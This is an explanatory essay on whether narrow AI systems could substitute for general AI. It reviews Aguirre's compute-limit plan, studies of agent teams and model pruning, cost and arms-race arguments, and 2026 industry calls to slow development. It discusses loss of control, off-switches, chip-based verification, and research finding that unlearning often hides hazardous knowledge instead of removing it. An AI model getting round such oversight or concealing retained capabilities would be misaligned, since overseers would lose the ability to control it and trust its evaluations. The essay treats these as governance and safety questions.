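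Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models mathematically how agents might divide up work without anyone assigning roles. Pairs of agents play a game in which each can go or defer. If both go, each loses 1; if both defer, each gets 3; if only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents without roles average 2.5 in equilibrium, while pairs that take complementary roles average 4. Each agent carries a record of its past behaviour, which the others can read imperfectly and use to guess who will go.

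Agents develop lasting roles when the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long the records persist, how well agents process what they read, how accurately they can read it, and how strong their shared conventions are. Even below this threshold, patterns in the records indicate whether roles will appear one by one or many suddenly at once. The operator of a platform for AI agents might therefore get a warning and could respond by, for example, making the records harder to read. However, dividing up work is only one part of general ability, and the theory still needs to be tested on real AI agents.

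### Teams of agents against single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of agents do better than one. They used nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The agents worked alone or in one of four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, they worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other three kinds used a coordinator, debate between agents, or both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

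| Task | Change in average score when a team replaced a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% with a coordinator, +2% with separate agents |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The financial work was easy to split among agents. A single agent searched news and filings one after another and covered too little, while a team with a coordinator searched them in parallel, which raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. Planning in Minecraft could not be split usefully. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup and an unnecessary inventory check to separate agents, then used much of its budget on messages.

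Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams may therefore lose their advantage on a given task as models improve. Small differences in the software and command-line results are unreliable, because each combination attempted only 20 problems. Coordinators did help contain mistakes. Errors, measured by the extra work that coordination failures caused, grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold under a coordinator, although the share of failed tasks rose much less. This fits Drexler's view that services should check one another.

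The financial result supports the patchwork hypothesis, and the Minecraft result supports Ngo's doubts about dividing tasks. Both raise problems for supporters of narrow AI, because narrow systems could combine into something general where tasks divide well, and may be unable to deliver the promised benefits where tasks do not.

However, all the agents in the experiment were general language models, and none of these studies combined strictly narrow systems, such as a protein predictor and a route planner. Language models can exchange instructions in plain English, but a protein predictor accepts only molecular data. Engineers can connect narrow parts for a fixed purpose, as they do with vision and planning in a self-driving car. For unforeseen tasks, someone or something would have to understand the task, choose the parts and interpret their outputs. If people did not do this, they would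 probably need the broad overseer that Ngo describes, and a ban on general AI would have to cover it.

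## A 2025 plan to forbid general AI, and the pressures against it

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out how governments could outlaw the most dangerous general AI systems. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, but the plan is his own, not the institute's. Karnofsky and Drexler mainly described safer ways to build AI, while Aguirre also describes how to stop people from building more dangerous kinds, so his plan is the most serious attempt to make the feasibility claim true.

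### What the plan would forbid

The ban consists of two limits on computing, which Aguirre measures in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model, or run one faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the work of 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips in early 2025. The training limit would keep models from becoming too capable, and the speed limit would keep them from working too fast for people to follow. When Aguirre wrote, no model had reached the training limit. Narrow systems would rarely come near it. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

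Below the limits, a developer's duties depend on how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. The appendices to Keep the Future Human give the tiers:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
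| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guarantee of bounded risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either computing limit | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Developers of a system strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm the system does even if nobody can prove they were careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies facing this liability will not build AGI until they can make it safe.

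The plan restricts breadth less than a demand for narrow AI would. By Aguirre's examples, AlphaFold and GPT-4 belong in the same tier, because AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality. He would also permit very capable general systems that only answer questions, though he admits it may be hard to build one that nobody can easily turn into an agent. This is probably the plan's weakest point, since people have strong reasons to let their systems act. He would not treat all narrow systems leniently, however. An expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it only gives advice.

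Aguirre would build "Tool AI" instead. He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky, to include limited systems that act by themselves, such as a program that bids in auctions. Scientists would get powerful specialised software. For broader jobs, engineers would connect limited components in ways that people can monitor, much as Drexler proposed. The government would fund an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI, including work on mathematical proofs that an off-switch works. Aguirre thinks this approach would deliver almost everything people want from AI, though he concedes that some cures would take longer.

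A collection of limited components could itself become general, as the patchwork hypothesis predicts. Aguirre's accounting rules offer some protection because they add up all the computing behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed to it. A large enough collection would therefore hit the limit even if none of its parts did, though a small, efficient one would not.

### Training a strong narrow model

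The plan assumes that developers can build narrow systems that perform well. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) looked for obstacles to doing so. The best models for mathematics and coding at the time also contained knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, and the researchers wanted to know when a developer could leave out such unrelated knowledge.

They began with an artificial task in which a network receives a string of zeros and ones and has to determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even. There are four of these basic tasks, each with its own four positions, and extra digits at the start of the string indicate which task to do. When those digits select all four tasks at once, the network has to determine whether the total number of ones in all 16 positions is odd or even.

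Of 40 networks trained on the basic tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task, while none of the 40 trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion examples.

The reason is that partial progress on an odd-or-even problem doesn't improve a network's accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant positions still does no better than a coin toss, so training has almost nothing to guide it. Four positions are few enough for a network to find. Once it can do the four basic tasks, it only has to combine four answers. For example, if three of the groups are odd and one is even, the total is odd. Networks with two hidden layers of neurons learned the combined task faster than networks with one. This fits the explanation, since the first layer could work out the parts and the second could combine them.

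If programming is like this, a model may need to learn many other things before it can program well. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a library of text. Some excellent systems, such as AlphaFold, learn from the data of a single field.

A developer could instead train a general model and cut it down. Michaud's team tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, keeping only its ability to predict Python code. They estimated how much each part of the model mattered for Python, removed the parts that mattered least, and briefly trained the rest on Python to repair the damage. For a given size and amount of data, the resulting model beat small models they trained from scratch or taught to imitate a larger model.

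However, removing parts at random worked about as well once the model had gone through the repair training. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or none that this method could find. The team also did not test whether the smaller model had lost its other skills. It may still have known some Roman history, for example. That wouldn't matter to a customer who wants a cheap coding assistant, but the model would be useless to someone who wants to be sure that it can do nothing else. The researchers add that their way of choosing what to remove was simple and that a better one might succeed. In the networks trained on the artificial task, an extra round of training that penalised large connections did erase an unwanted skill while keeping the wanted one.

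Work from late 2026 makes careful cutting look more promising. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If most neurons have a function that people can identify, developers should be able to choose what to remove better than chance.

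But even if a neuron has only one job, that job may be shared among many neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Larger models spread the work even more widely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons to process each word or word fragment and the largest about 286,000. And a neuron that only tracks brackets might be as useful for chemistry as for Python.

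Some direct evidence also suggests that removing knowledge is hard. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A convincing test of narrowing would remove every skill except Python and then try hard to bring the others back.

Aguirre's plan would have a problem even if narrow systems could be successfully cut out of general ones. His accounting rules count the computing that went into a larger model toward the total for any small model that learned from it. If the best narrow systems can only be made from very large general ones, the ban would rule out those narrow systems too.

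### Why developers choose general models

In mathematics, general models quickly overtook specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's purpose-built systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, scored 35, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. General models still lead in 2026. They also tend to improve in many fields at once. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a major advance in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work.

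Specialised systems still lead in predicting protein structures. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), uses AlphaFold as its main example of the benefits of choosing data, design and tests for one problem. Protein prediction probably differs from mathematics and programming because it depends on molecular data, while people write proofs and programs in text, which general models learn from in bulk.

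Cost favours general models even where performance is equal. Suppose that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each task, while a separate narrow model costs $20 million per task. In millions of dollars, the cost of covering n tasks is then

general: 1,000 + n

narrow: 20n

For 52 tasks, the narrow models are still slightly cheaper, at $1,040 million against $1,052 million for the general model. From the 53rd task on, the general model is cheaper, and each further task adds $19 million to the savings. A company that served a thousand tasks would spend $2 billion with the general model instead of $20 billion with narrow ones.

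Even a hospital that needs only one tool may find a general model cheaper than a narrow one. If somebody else has already paid for the general model, using it costs the hospital $1 million plus the developer's fee, compared with $20 million for a narrow model. To be worth the difference, the narrow model has to be a good deal better, or safer in some way the hospital cares about. Aguirre's limits would remove the largest general models from this market, but those below the limits would keep their cost advantage.

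The possible revenue is an even stronger attraction. As Aguirre says, a company with a general model does not have to choose an industry, and if the model can replace workers outright, the company can compete for a share of the wages in a world economy of about $100 trillion. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, which no company could claim for a narrow model such as a protein predictor.

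In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that general chatbots make too many errors to be profitable and that companies should concentrate on tools built for particular problems. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars and Google DeepMind's scientific systems as examples to follow, and cited a study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilot projects saw little or no return. This result is a reason to doubt the chatbots of 2025, but the study did not show that narrow tools would have earned more, and general models have improved a great deal since.

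Goldfeder's team, which includes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, makes a more principled case for specialisation. A system with limited resources does better if it uses them on fewer tasks, and training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. They expect a machine that folds both proteins and laundry to do each job worse than a specialised machine would. But they also observe that some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the network. This weakens the case for separate products, because a single general model may be able to provide the same specialisation.

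They want a system that can quickly learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people cannot do. Each skill would be specialised, but the system that acquires them would have no fixed limits, much like Drexler's service for developing new services. It would therefore not be narrow in the sense that matters for safety. Their argument is about performance, and it should give little reassurance to someone worried about loss of control.

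### Whether rivals would hold back

A company or country that would prefer a world without general AI may still build it for fear that a rival will. Game theorists would describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading laboratories. Suppose that two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build general AI, and value the results as follows:

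| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (2 instead of 1). The same is true of B, so both build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Aguirre replies that the prize does not exist. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the side that builds it first gains nothing, and every government, including its own, loses control of its country. If the builder somehow does keep control, its rivals will see the system as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it, perhaps by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. The likely result is war. Every outcome in the table in which anyone builds would then be worth 0 to both sides, so neither would have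 a reason to race.

This is a good argument for people who are sure that control is impossible, but many leaders are not sure. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of keeping control, and that the values in the table apply if control holds and everyone gets 0 if it fails. Building alone is then worth 2 to A, so if B holds back, A does better by holding back too and getting 3. But if B builds, A gets 1 by building too and only 0.5 by holding back. Each side will therefore hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. A leader who puts the chance of control above 75% will build even if the rival holds back.

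Aguirre cites the end of the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that neither could win a nuclear war and agreed to reduce their arsenals. The comparison is encouraging, but the two countries had less room to disagree about what nuclear weapons would do than governments have about AGI. Aguirre grants that AGI at about the human level might be manageable. A government could hope to build AGI at that level and stop, though he expects competition and the system's ability to improve itself to push development further.

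Verification is therefore essential, and Aguirre thinks the chip industry makes it practical. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Security features in the chips could let an authority check where they are. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that a chip is nearby. The authority could also require regular permission for a chip to keep working. The United States would begin by asking companies to stop training runs above the limit, then negotiate with China and others to set up an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

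Inspectors could count computing without reading anybody's data or code. But computing measures a model's size, not its breadth, and more efficient methods keep reducing the amount required. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in five years, the level at which his plan only begins to require reports. The agency could lower the limit, but it would then have to monitor more and more ordinary hardware. Aguirre accepts this and presents the limits as a way to gain time.

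One government has shown that it can restrain general models at home. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed what it could do. But these restrictions were temporary and applied to finished products. An agreement between rivals not to train such models would be much harder to reach.

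### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, nor does it advocate narrow systems.

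Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, while promising that progress would still seem fast. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. In both essays, he assumes that companies will keep building general models. Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also questioned how much longer laboratories could responsibly continue at maximum speed.

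The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, which calls for a moratorium on superintelligence, comes closer to Aguirre's position. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. But the moratorium would limit how capable AI may become, without restricting general systems below that level.

The 2026 calls are still relevant to narrow AI because they confirm that people inside the laboratories feel the pressure to race and want outside help to resist it. Slowing down would also require many of the same tools as a ban. If governments learn to monitor large training runs to slow them down, they could later use the same methods to forbid some.
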